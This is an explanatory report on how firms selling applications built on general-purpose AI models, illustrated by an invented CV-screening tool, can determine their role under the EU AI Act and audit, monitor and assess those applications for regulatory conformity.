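# Auditing and Monitoring Applications Built on General-Purpose AI Models for Regulatory Conformity

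## Models, applications and the duty to show conformity

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, can perform many distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. A company can pay for access to such a model over the internet, add its own instructions, data and interface, and sell the result for a stated purpose, such as sorting job applicants or checking insurance claims. That product is an application, which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) calls an "AI system". For some purposes, the law requires the seller to show before release that the application meets certain requirements, and to keep checking it while customers use it. The seller then has to vouch for behaviour that comes largely from a model that another company trained, runs and can change.

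### One model, many applications

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main legal example because it regulates both the model and the application. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by degree of risk, and the Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline updated in October 2026, describes the resulting law as regulating applications by risk and models by capability.

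Risk in this sense depends on what the application is for. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission counts CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in transport among the high-risk uses, and says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. The same model can draft restaurant menus in one product and rank job applicants in another. Its parameters are identical in both, but the instructions, the input data and the consequences of a wrong output for people differ. "High-risk" in the Act's sense therefore describes an application rather than a model, although the Act does put extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Whether a model is in that group doesn't determine whether an application built on it is high-risk, since such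 a model can run a spelling checker and a less advanced one can run a tool that decides who gets an interview.

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a firm sells employers a CV-screening tool. For each job application, the tool calls a hosted model, which returns an assessment of the candidate for the employer's recruiters to use. The tool handles 2,000 job applications a month, 800 of them from women. The company that developed the model and put it on the market is the model provider. The firm that built the tool and sells it under its own name is the application provider, and it is responsible for the tool's conformity. The employer, which uses the tool in its own hiring, is the deployer. The applicants have no contract with any of these companies, and most will never learn which model processed their CV.

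### Audit, monitoring, benchmark, conformity assessment

People use these four words loosely, and much confusion about AI compliance comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If the model behind the CV tool scores well on a public test of reading comprehension, the score is at most indirect evidence about the tool, because the test's designers had never seen the firm's instructions to the model, the employer's vacancies or the CVs that arrive each month.

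An audit is a structured check of whether an organisation, a model or an application meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. The criteria have to exist beforehand, so an auditor asked whether the CV tool is "fair" will first want to know by what measure, for which groups and with what tolerance.

Monitoring is the continued collection and review of data on an application in use, to check whether what was true at release is still true. In the example, the data would include what the tool did with each month's 2,000 job applications and whether anything changed about the 800 from women.

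Conformity assessment is a legal procedure for showing, before release, that an application meets the requirements of the law. It determines whether the provider may put that product on the market for a particular purpose. Who carries it out depends on the type of application. Audit findings and test results can serve as evidence, but an assessment based only on benchmark scores would contain little about the application itself.

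This evidence matters so much in hiring partly because, as the Commission's overview notes, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Since a rejected applicant cannot simply obtain the tool's reasons and check them, anyone who wants to know has to look at records and at how the tool treats many people.

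### The law as it now stands

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. An amendment of 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the stages that matter most for applications. Its text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For the parties in the example the calendar is now this:

| Date | What starts | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
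| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Model provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | Model provider |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, among them employment | Application provider and deployer of the CV tool |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Makers of, for example, AI safety components; not the CV tool |

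The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Several papers from 2026 still give that outdated date.

Secondary sources also disagree about when the legislators adopted the amendment. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. The European Parliament timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date. That cannot be right for both Parliament and the Council, because EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval only on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which also warned organisations against reading it as a broad pause.

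The model provider's duties have applied without pause since August 2025, although the article on fines for model providers did not apply for the first year. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to the companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The AI Office has opened a separate channel for those companies to report a model provider they believe breaks the rules. The firm with the CV tool can therefore already report its supplier, sixteen months before the high-risk rules apply to the firm itself.

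The amendment clarifies a grace period for high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules apply in December 2027. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before then, it may keep selling units of the same type without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the provider must comply in full, including the conformity assessment. This wording suits machines made in numbered units better than software that calls a hosted AI model. The recital on the grace period does not settle whether a new AI model behind an unchanged interface counts as a significant change, so a firm that relies on the grace period could lose it when its supplier replaces the model.

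The original Act empowered the Commission to prescribe a template for providers' plans for monitoring their applications after release. The amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start.

The other change concerns sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, which a company may need to find out whether its tool disadvantages a group. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk applications process such data to detect and correct bias. Where strictly necessary, deployers and providers of other systems and models may do so too. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends,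 whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data, which on a plain reading would stop the company from sending them to the hosted model. The legislators wanted the permission to be available early so that providers can lawfully test for bias while they prepare.

### The state of the standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk applications are general, and harmonised standards turn them into technical specifications that an engineer or a quality manager can follow. The Commission requests these standards, and a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts those for AI. Once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, an application that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of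 proof, so an authority that doubts the application's conformity has to disprove it. A provider that doesn't follow such a standard can still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate conformity entirely by itself.

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards were due in April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025.

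One standard now exists, EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that a provider of AI systems must run, meaning its internal procedures for governance, documentation and control over the life cycle. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The standard has carried a presumption of conformity only since 14 October, when it was cited in the Official Journal through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament timeline gives October 2026 as the publication date, but that is the month of the citation.

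If the firm with the CV tool follows the standard EN 18286, authorities will presume that its quality management meets the requirements in Article 17 of the Act. The presumption does not cover the tool's accuracy, the data behind it or the recruiter's ability to overrule it. A certificate under the older international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute because, as the European Commission points out, that standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

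As of October 2026, the other standards were still under development, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It refers providers of these models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

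### What the delay was for

The Commission proposed the postponement. The recitals of the adopted text attribute it to delays in preparing standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and arrangements for conformity assessment, and in setting up the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. The European Parliament and Council considered that starting on 2 August 2026 anyway would have raised implementation costs by more than keeping that date could justify.

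Commentators disagree about how much of this is due to the missing standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli pointed out that standards are voluntary and providers can show compliance in other ways, so the Act can legally apply without them. But it cannot apply without enforcement structures in the member states, which were not fully in place. On that reading, the governments' delay was the larger cause. The argument is legally sound, but in practice the missing standards are a bigger problem than the missing enforcement structures for a small firm that has to work out for itself how to prove "appropriate" accuracy.

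Vera Lúcia Raposo made a harsher criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the postponement solved nothing and mostly bought Brussels time, because the Act's difficulties lie in its design. (The essay gives the delay for Annex III uses as seventeen months, but 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is sixteen.) Raposo argued that the standards are meant to apply across sectors as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, so one that works in healthcare may mean very little in law enforcement. Few bodies, she added, are competent to assess a product under several EU laws at once. She also noted that the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a threshold that few companies outside the leading developers can reliably check. If she is right, a provider that could not comply in 2026 because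 there was no standard may still be waiting when the new date arrives. The campaign group The Good Lobby was more patient. It granted that the amendment had given Europe more time and wanted to see how Brussels would use it.

The essay appeared on 1 September 2026, six weeks before the Official Journal cited EN 18286. The citation does not resolve the essay's complaint about sectors, because EN 18286 is itself a standard for all sectors. This probably does the least harm in quality management, because a document-control procedure can look much the same in a hospital and a recruitment firm. It will be harder to make specifications for accuracy or datasets work across sectors.

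The new timetable also has less slack than the sixteen-month delay suggests. The Commission first proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The adopted text instead sets fixed dates and instructs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, so the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. That is only one case, and the Commission may get faster, but if the remaining standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the presumption of conformity to be available on the first day. A firm that waited for the full set before preparing would then have about three months to do the work.

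## Deciding who is responsible and which assessment route applies

Before planning any testing, the firm with the CV tool has to determine whether the product is an AI system under the Act, whether its intended purpose is on the high-risk list, whether an exception applies, which company counts as the provider, and which assessment procedure that company must follow. If the product is not an AI system or its intended purpose is not on the list, the high-risk rules do not apply to it.

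### Is the application high-risk?

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist on its AI Act Service Desk, begins with the definition of an AI system. The key requirement is that the software infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. A script that follows a programmer's rule to reject every form with an empty field would probably fall outside the definition. The CV tool meets the definition because the language model infers an assessment from the text of the CV.

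The next step on the checklist is to identify the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its documentation. Two routes lead into the high-risk category. The first, Annex I, covers AI in products that already need third-party assessment under EU product law. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI feature that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The second route, Annex III, is a list of sensitive uses. Its employment entry, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, includes screening CVs and evaluating candidates, both of which the CV tool does.

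Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a tool on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, or only prepares an assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so recruitment software that profiles candidates can't rely on the fourth condition, even if recruiters make the final choice. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A model that reads a CV and returns an assessment of the candidate fits that definition closely. A program that only converts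 CVs into a common file format could probably use the exception.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may also be high-risk even if a person makes that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026), reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be law, but authorities will start from them, so a provider that departs from them needs written reasons. A provider that relies on the exception must in any case document its assessment before release, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request.

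### Who counts as the provider

The firm starts out as the provider of the CV tool. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which carries the amended text, sets out three ways another company can take over that role.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the obligations differently, so an employer that wants its own logo on the CV tool should settle in writing who does what.

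A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act expressly includes general-purpose systems in the second case, such as a chat assistant that a company licenses for office work. On a plain reading, an employer that sets up such an assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Many employers could become providers this way without realizing it, because the setup takes no programming.

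In all three cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the 2026 amendment, it must still give the new provider technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer with the repurposed chat assistant may therefore have all the duties of a provider but no right to the vendor's help.

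Supplying the model doesn't make the model provider the provider of the CV tool, but it and the firm must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply. The amended article lists AI models among the supplies that require such an agreement, and the exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, failing to cooperate or to conclude the agreement as required can now lead to fines.

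### What makes a modification substantial

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. This definition determines whether another company becomes the provider and, under the European Commission's *Article 43*, whether the system needs a new conformity assessment. It probably also governs the grace period for older systems, since a recital of the original Act treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

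The definition is difficult to apply to software built on a language model. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the chatbot's assessment, the company rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. They argue that no reassessment follows, because the model's weights are unchanged. They also argue that giving the model new instructions or adding small modules trained for a task does not clearly cross the threshold.

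They are right that such changes matter, but they read the law too narrowly. The definition concerns compliance and doesn't mention weights, and a doubled error rate could well breach the Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy. However, nobody knows whether compliance has suffered until somebody measures it, and the Act sets no number at which an error rate becomes inappropriate. A provider can reduce this uncertainty by specifying in advance the changes it expects and their limits, and assessing those changes from the start. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 states explicitly that changes the provider determined and documented in this way are not substantial modifications.

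The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank with industry members.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It can make a company the provider of a *model*, with the duties that apply to general-purpose models. Who provides the application is a separate question. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes a company a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

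Computing power here means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations of training. For common language models, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training.

Suppose the model behind the CV tool has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold, one third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The employer then fine-tunes the model on two years of job applications. Three passes through 48,000 applications of, say, 1,500 tokens each make 216 million tokens. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.16 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.04 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about 1/23,000 of the threshold.

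Often the modifier cannot know or estimate how much computing power the original training took, so the guidelines substitute one third of a fixed figure. That figure is 10²³ FLOP for most models and 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the lower figure is also the indicative threshold above which a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose. One third of it is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the employer would still be about 3,200 times below that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that a modifier's obligations are limited to the modification, so even a company that crossed the threshold would not have to document the entire model.

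Almost no employers and few software firms will become model providers in this way. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects hiring. If the employer's past decisions favoured men, 216 million tokens may be plenty to teach the model the same preference. That change would fall below the compute threshold but could still count as a substantial modification.

### Internal control or a notified body

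Once the provider is known, Article 43 determines the procedure. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own work. The procedure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verify that its development process and post-release monitoring plan match that documentation. Annex VII instead assigns the checking to a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a member state.

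| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | An independent body that the provider chooses and pays |
| What they check | Quality management, technical documentation, development process and monitoring plan | Quality management and technical documentation, with access to data and, if necessary, further tests |
| After approval | The provider keeps its own assessment up to date | The body carries out periodic audits and must approve relevant changes |
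| Annex III uses | Employment, education, credit, migration and the other uses in points 2 to 8; biometrics if the provider has fully applied the standards | Biometrics in all other cases |

AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added. The 2026 amendment clarified that the high-risk label alone doesn't require a manufacturer to use third-party assessment if the product law offers another option.

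The CV tool falls under point 4 of Annex III, so the firm uses internal control, and no outsider has to review the tool before it reaches employers. An authority can demand the file later, but the company that earns money from the tool makes the first judgement on whether it treats 800 women a month fairly. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to employment and the other uses in points 2 to 8, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

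Biometrics, which includes remote identification by face, is the only area in Annex III where a provider must meet a condition to choose internal control. It must have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for requirements such as data, accuracy and human oversight. EN 18286 does not meet this condition because it covers quality management, which is in another section of the Act. Until standards or common specifications exist for the relevant requirements, a biometrics provider has to go to a notified body.

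Limited capacity among notified bodies constrains that route, and delays in designating them were among the European Commission's reasons for proposing the amendment. Bodies that already assess products under Annex I legislation have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, almost two months after the rules for biometrics begin. As a last resort, a notified body may ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot grant this access unless its supplier agrees, so it should obtain that agreement before applying for assessment.

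The ownership of the model also affects who supervises the application afterwards. If one company or corporate group develops both the model and the application, the AI Office has exclusive competence, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products under Annex I. The AI Office would therefore supervise the model provider if it launched its own CV tool, whereas a national authority supervises the firm in the example.

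### The same tool with one fact changed

The outcomes differ considerably once the employer does more than use the tool as delivered:

| What the employer does | Provider of the application | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool as sold | The firm | The firm carries out internal control |
| Puts its own name on the tool | The employer | The employer takes on the provider's duties; the firm must hand over documentation and give access |
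| Fine-tunes the model in a way the firm had not planned, and compliance suffers | The employer | The employer needs a new conformity assessment |
| Fine-tunes the model within limits the firm had assessed | The firm | The existing assessment stands |
| Sets up a general chat assistant to rank applicants instead | The employer | The employer needs a first assessment, possibly without the vendor's help |

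The provider of the *model* stays the same in all of these cases, given the amount of fine-tuning calculated above. The firm also remains the provider of the tool for its other customers.

An employer that takes over the role needs a quality management system, a technical file and a monitoring plan, even if it only wants its own logo on the system. If it fine-tunes the model on its past hiring decisions, that data would also have to meet the quality criteria in Article 10, which include an examination for possible bias. Most employers would do better to ask the firm to make the change and cover it in the firm's own assessment.

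### Legal roles and actual control

The table assumes that the firm's work can be clearly separated from the employer's, which critics doubt. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the draft Act's separate roles for provider and user fit poorly with systems that several organisations develop and adapt together. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) take up this criticism in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* and propose a remedy, which they tested on a real recruitment tool.

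One method draws a decision process as a network. A "site" is a piece of information, such as an application, a list of criteria or a score. A "channel" is a step that turns one piece of information into another, and a person or a machine may perform it. The network has no loops, and each site comes out of at most one channel, so an assessor can trace forward from a step that might be biased to everything it influences, or back from a harm, such as an unjust rejection, to the steps that contributed. Each step has a responsible actor, so the assessor can compare a company's formal duties with its actual influence.

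The test case was a municipality that wanted to know how a commercial tool would fit into its hiring. The tool's chatbot interviewed candidates, and a separate module scored each answer in isolation. The vendor had classified the tool as high-risk but stressed that it only supported recruiters. Using documents, a demonstration and four interviews, the assessors found this description incomplete. The vendor sometimes outsourced the scoring to human scorers, who saw the whole interview and therefore more clues to a candidate's background. Recruiters could not see whether a person or a model had produced a score. They could open individual answers but could not edit the scores, so accepting the ranking took far less effort than disagreeing with it. The vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models, but its tests and risk management did not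 fully cover the human scorers or recruiters' tendency to defer to the ranking.

After mapping the municipality's high-volume hiring process with the help of ten more interviews, Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the tool to it. The tool could filter applicants before the usual video interviews, score them alongside the recruiters, or replace the interviews and produce the shortlist. Recruiters keep their own judgement of everyone who passes the filter in the first version, but in the last they choose from a list compiled by the software alone. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the municipality is the deployer in all three versions, although the recruiters' control over who gets the job varies a great deal.

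For the CV tool, such a map would be short. The employer writes the vacancy criteria, the firm writes the instructions, the hosted model produces the assessment and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Drawing the map would raise an early question about whether the recruiter or the model is making the selection if recruiters have only thirty seconds per candidate.

The evidence for the method is thin. Three months after the assessment, the municipality had introduced new checkpoints and documentation routines, and staff described the work as demanding but useful. Nobody ran a checklist audit of the same tool for comparison, so it is unclear how much a checklist would have missed. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that did the assessment. The map does not change the legal roles. It is probably most useful before the contract is signed, when the vendor and the employer can still assign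 each step to whoever controls it.

### What other laws ask for

A firm that sells outside the EU faces different demands for evidence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The CV firm has no duties under this law. It can read its supplier's reports if the supplier is large enough, but they will contain little about how the model evaluates job applicants.

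South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in hiring. Companies that offer high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results, user protections and human supervision, and must keep documents to prove it. A company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its product is in the category. The law encourages but does not require certification before release, and the government announced that it would not fine companies for at least the first year. Much of the firm's European file should be reusable in Korea, but it would not be enough in New York City, whose bias-audit law requires an independent auditor for automated hiring tools.

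## Dividing the audit between the company, the model and the application

Under internal control, the firm with the CV tool can check its own work, but most of what it has to check comes from the model provider. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines each product built on it.

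### Three layers and what passes between them

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The developer's procedures, incentives and management | The model's capabilities and limitations | The product's purpose and its effects on people |
| Timing | Before developers adapt the model for products | After initial training, before release | Before release and continuously afterwards |
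| Inputs | Staff, facilities, internal documents, training data | The model, its training data and its objectives | The product's inputs and outputs, plus results from the other two audits |
| Outputs | Full report to management; extracts for authorities and customers | Report on limitations, for redesign and for customers | Logs of effects in use; a public summary |

Governance auditors check whether the developer's management and quality procedures can catch the risks of a general-purpose model. They also compile a chronological record of how the company built the model and identify who is responsible for each kind of failure. Governance audits need the deepest access, because auditors can learn little from a written procedure about whether anyone follows it.

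Model auditors don't know how customers will use the model, so they look for properties that carry over to many uses. The paper suggests performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness it names TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and warns that a good score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. The paper deliberately omits discrimination from this list. Auditors can find biased training data at this layer, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. Testing whether the CV tool disadvantages the 800 women a month therefore belongs in the application audit.

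The application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and whether it falls within the uses the model provider intended. In the impact audit, they look only at how the outputs affect people, regardless of the product's purpose or design. Auditors usually need only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see inside the model, so a firm that uses another company's model can usually have its application audited without that company's help.

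Suppose a model audit shows that the model reads CVs in Polish less reliably than CVs in English. The provider records this in the documentation it gives customers, and the CV tool's auditor checks whether the firm excluded Polish CVs or tested them separately. If the firm's logs later show that recruiters overrule the tool more often for Polish applicants, the firm reports this to the provider, which can retrain the model or correct the documentation. The governance auditor checks whether the provider has a procedure for receiving and acting on such reports.

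Although harm occurs in applications, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues argue that auditors should also examine developers, who can manage some risks better at the source, such as those from badly chosen training data. They considered auditing the governance of downstream companies too, but thought there were too many for this to be practical. Article 17 of the AI Act goes further by requiring every provider of a high-risk application to run a quality management system. The CV firm therefore has to audit its own management, and depends on others for any audit of its supplier's management.

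The design combines established practices from IT auditing, model testing and product certification. The paper does not include a trial in which auditors applied all three layers to a real model and a product built on it.

### From internal checks to a regime of audits

An earlier design, from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020), kept the auditors inside the company and divided the audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and other artifacts, testing, and reflection. It aimed to find risks while the company could still change or cancel the product. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) counts this design among the procedures that are too narrow for models with many uses.

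In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) read the Commission's draft AI Act as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, although the draft hardly used the word "auditing". They treated conformity assessment as an audit before release and post-market monitoring as its continuation afterwards. They mainly asked for verifiable criteria and stronger safeguards where providers check themselves.

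Both complaints still apply to the CV tool, which has no harmonised standard for accuracy and no compulsory outside assessor. Under the three-layer design of 2023, outside auditors would work at every layer, because internal auditors may collude with colleagues, and managers can ignore findings that threaten sales. A policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute likewise recommends mandatory third-party audits and periodic re-audits.

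### Internal audit and continuous assessment

Two later designs turn these ideas into routines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts the internal audit department that banks and listed companies already have, whose auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they check. The other design, continuous auditing-based conformity assessment, uses software for most of the fieldwork. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) applies it to the AI Act, and ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out the procedure. ETSI is a European standards body, but this document is a technical specification and not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The method's developers are from Fraunhofer FOKUS, which played a key role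 in writing the specification, and one of them, Großmann, chairs ETSI's working group on AI.

Internal auditors begin by ranking the company's risks, tracing how each could lead to harm and listing the controls that should prevent it. The board approves an audit plan, typically for 12 months. The auditors then interview staff, read records and test whether each control is well designed and works in practice. They report each finding to management and the board with a risk rating, a recommendation, an owner and a deadline, and later ask for evidence that the problem is fixed.

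In continuous assessment, the provider first compiles every requirement that applies to the product into one specification, then translates each requirement into risks, metrics, thresholds and a measurement frequency. Software collects logs, data samples and test results, compares them with the thresholds and updates the product's conformity status. A new model version or a drop in performance can trigger another cycle, which also shows whether an earlier correction worked.

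For the CV tool, software could check all 2,000 applications every month, whereas an auditor would sample them. But the software would measure only what somebody had decided to measure. An auditor who sits with recruiters for a day might notice that they never open the CVs of low-rated candidates, even if no metric covers this.

Gomez and colleagues list evidence and control tests for each phase of a model's life. Most of the tests have an equivalent in a small firm:

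| Phase | Evidence at the model developer | Control test | Equivalent for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, board minutes, risk limits | Find a case where the framework stopped or changed a release | Find a release that the firm delayed because of a test result |
| Data governance | Records of data origin, privacy assessments, filtering logs | Trace a worrying output back to its source data | Trace a wrong assessment back to the CV and the instructions |
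| Model development | Stored model parameters, change logs, bias tests | Confirm that the evaluated and released versions are identical | Compare the model identifier in the test record with the live one |
| Evaluation before release | Unredacted reports of simulated attacks, capability tests | Check that fixes address causes, not just the prompts that exposed them | Reword a CV that caused an error and test it again |
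| Monitoring after release | Access logs, incident reports | Check that an incident led to a change in the model, controls or policy | Follow one employer's complaint from receipt to correction |

These tests matter because a company can have good paperwork while its controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

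Continuous assessment is weak in a different way because the audited company writes the metrics and thresholds in every variant, including certification by an outside body. An outside auditor can verify or accept them, and the company must justify each threshold by the product's intended use. Even so, a firm that assesses itself could set a lenient threshold for differences between men and women and stay "compliant" for years. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to supply precise thresholds, which would leave companies less room to do this. The specification also lets a product's assessment automatically query the assessment of a supplier's model, which would suit the CV firm if its supplier offered such an interface.

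Neither design has been tested much. Gomez and colleagues illustrate theirs with invented risks and findings and report no trial. The worked examples in the ETSI specification, including a support assistant that might leak personal data, are also invented. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the continuous method on a real system that answered questions about medical images, but they applied only part of a questionnaire that notified bodies use for AI in medical devices. The trial shows that a team can turn some requirements into automatic measurements, but not that the results would satisfy an authority or that the method works when another company hosts the model. In a conference presentation, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch acknowledges that some assessment remains manual, that the choice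 of metrics can be subjective and that some aspects of quality can't be measured.

Knoblauch and Großmann describe the result as a continuously valid declaration of conformity. Under the AI Act, the provider draws up that declaration and takes responsibility for it. The software can warn the provider that the declaration may no longer be valid, but someone there still has to decide what to do.

### Choosing the auditor

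Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signatories whose models may pose systemic risk should separate four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. Internal audit falls under the last of these. The Code does not bind the CV firm, but separation is sensible there too, so that the person who writes the tool's instructions is not also the one who assures the board that they are fair.

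An internal auditor has the widest access and knows how the company works, but outsiders may doubt the result because the company is auditing itself. A contracted auditor brings experience from other companies, but the client has to share sensitive information with an outsider who may also hope to sell it consulting services. For large developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024, a path that would also suit a small firm that cannot yet employ an auditor.

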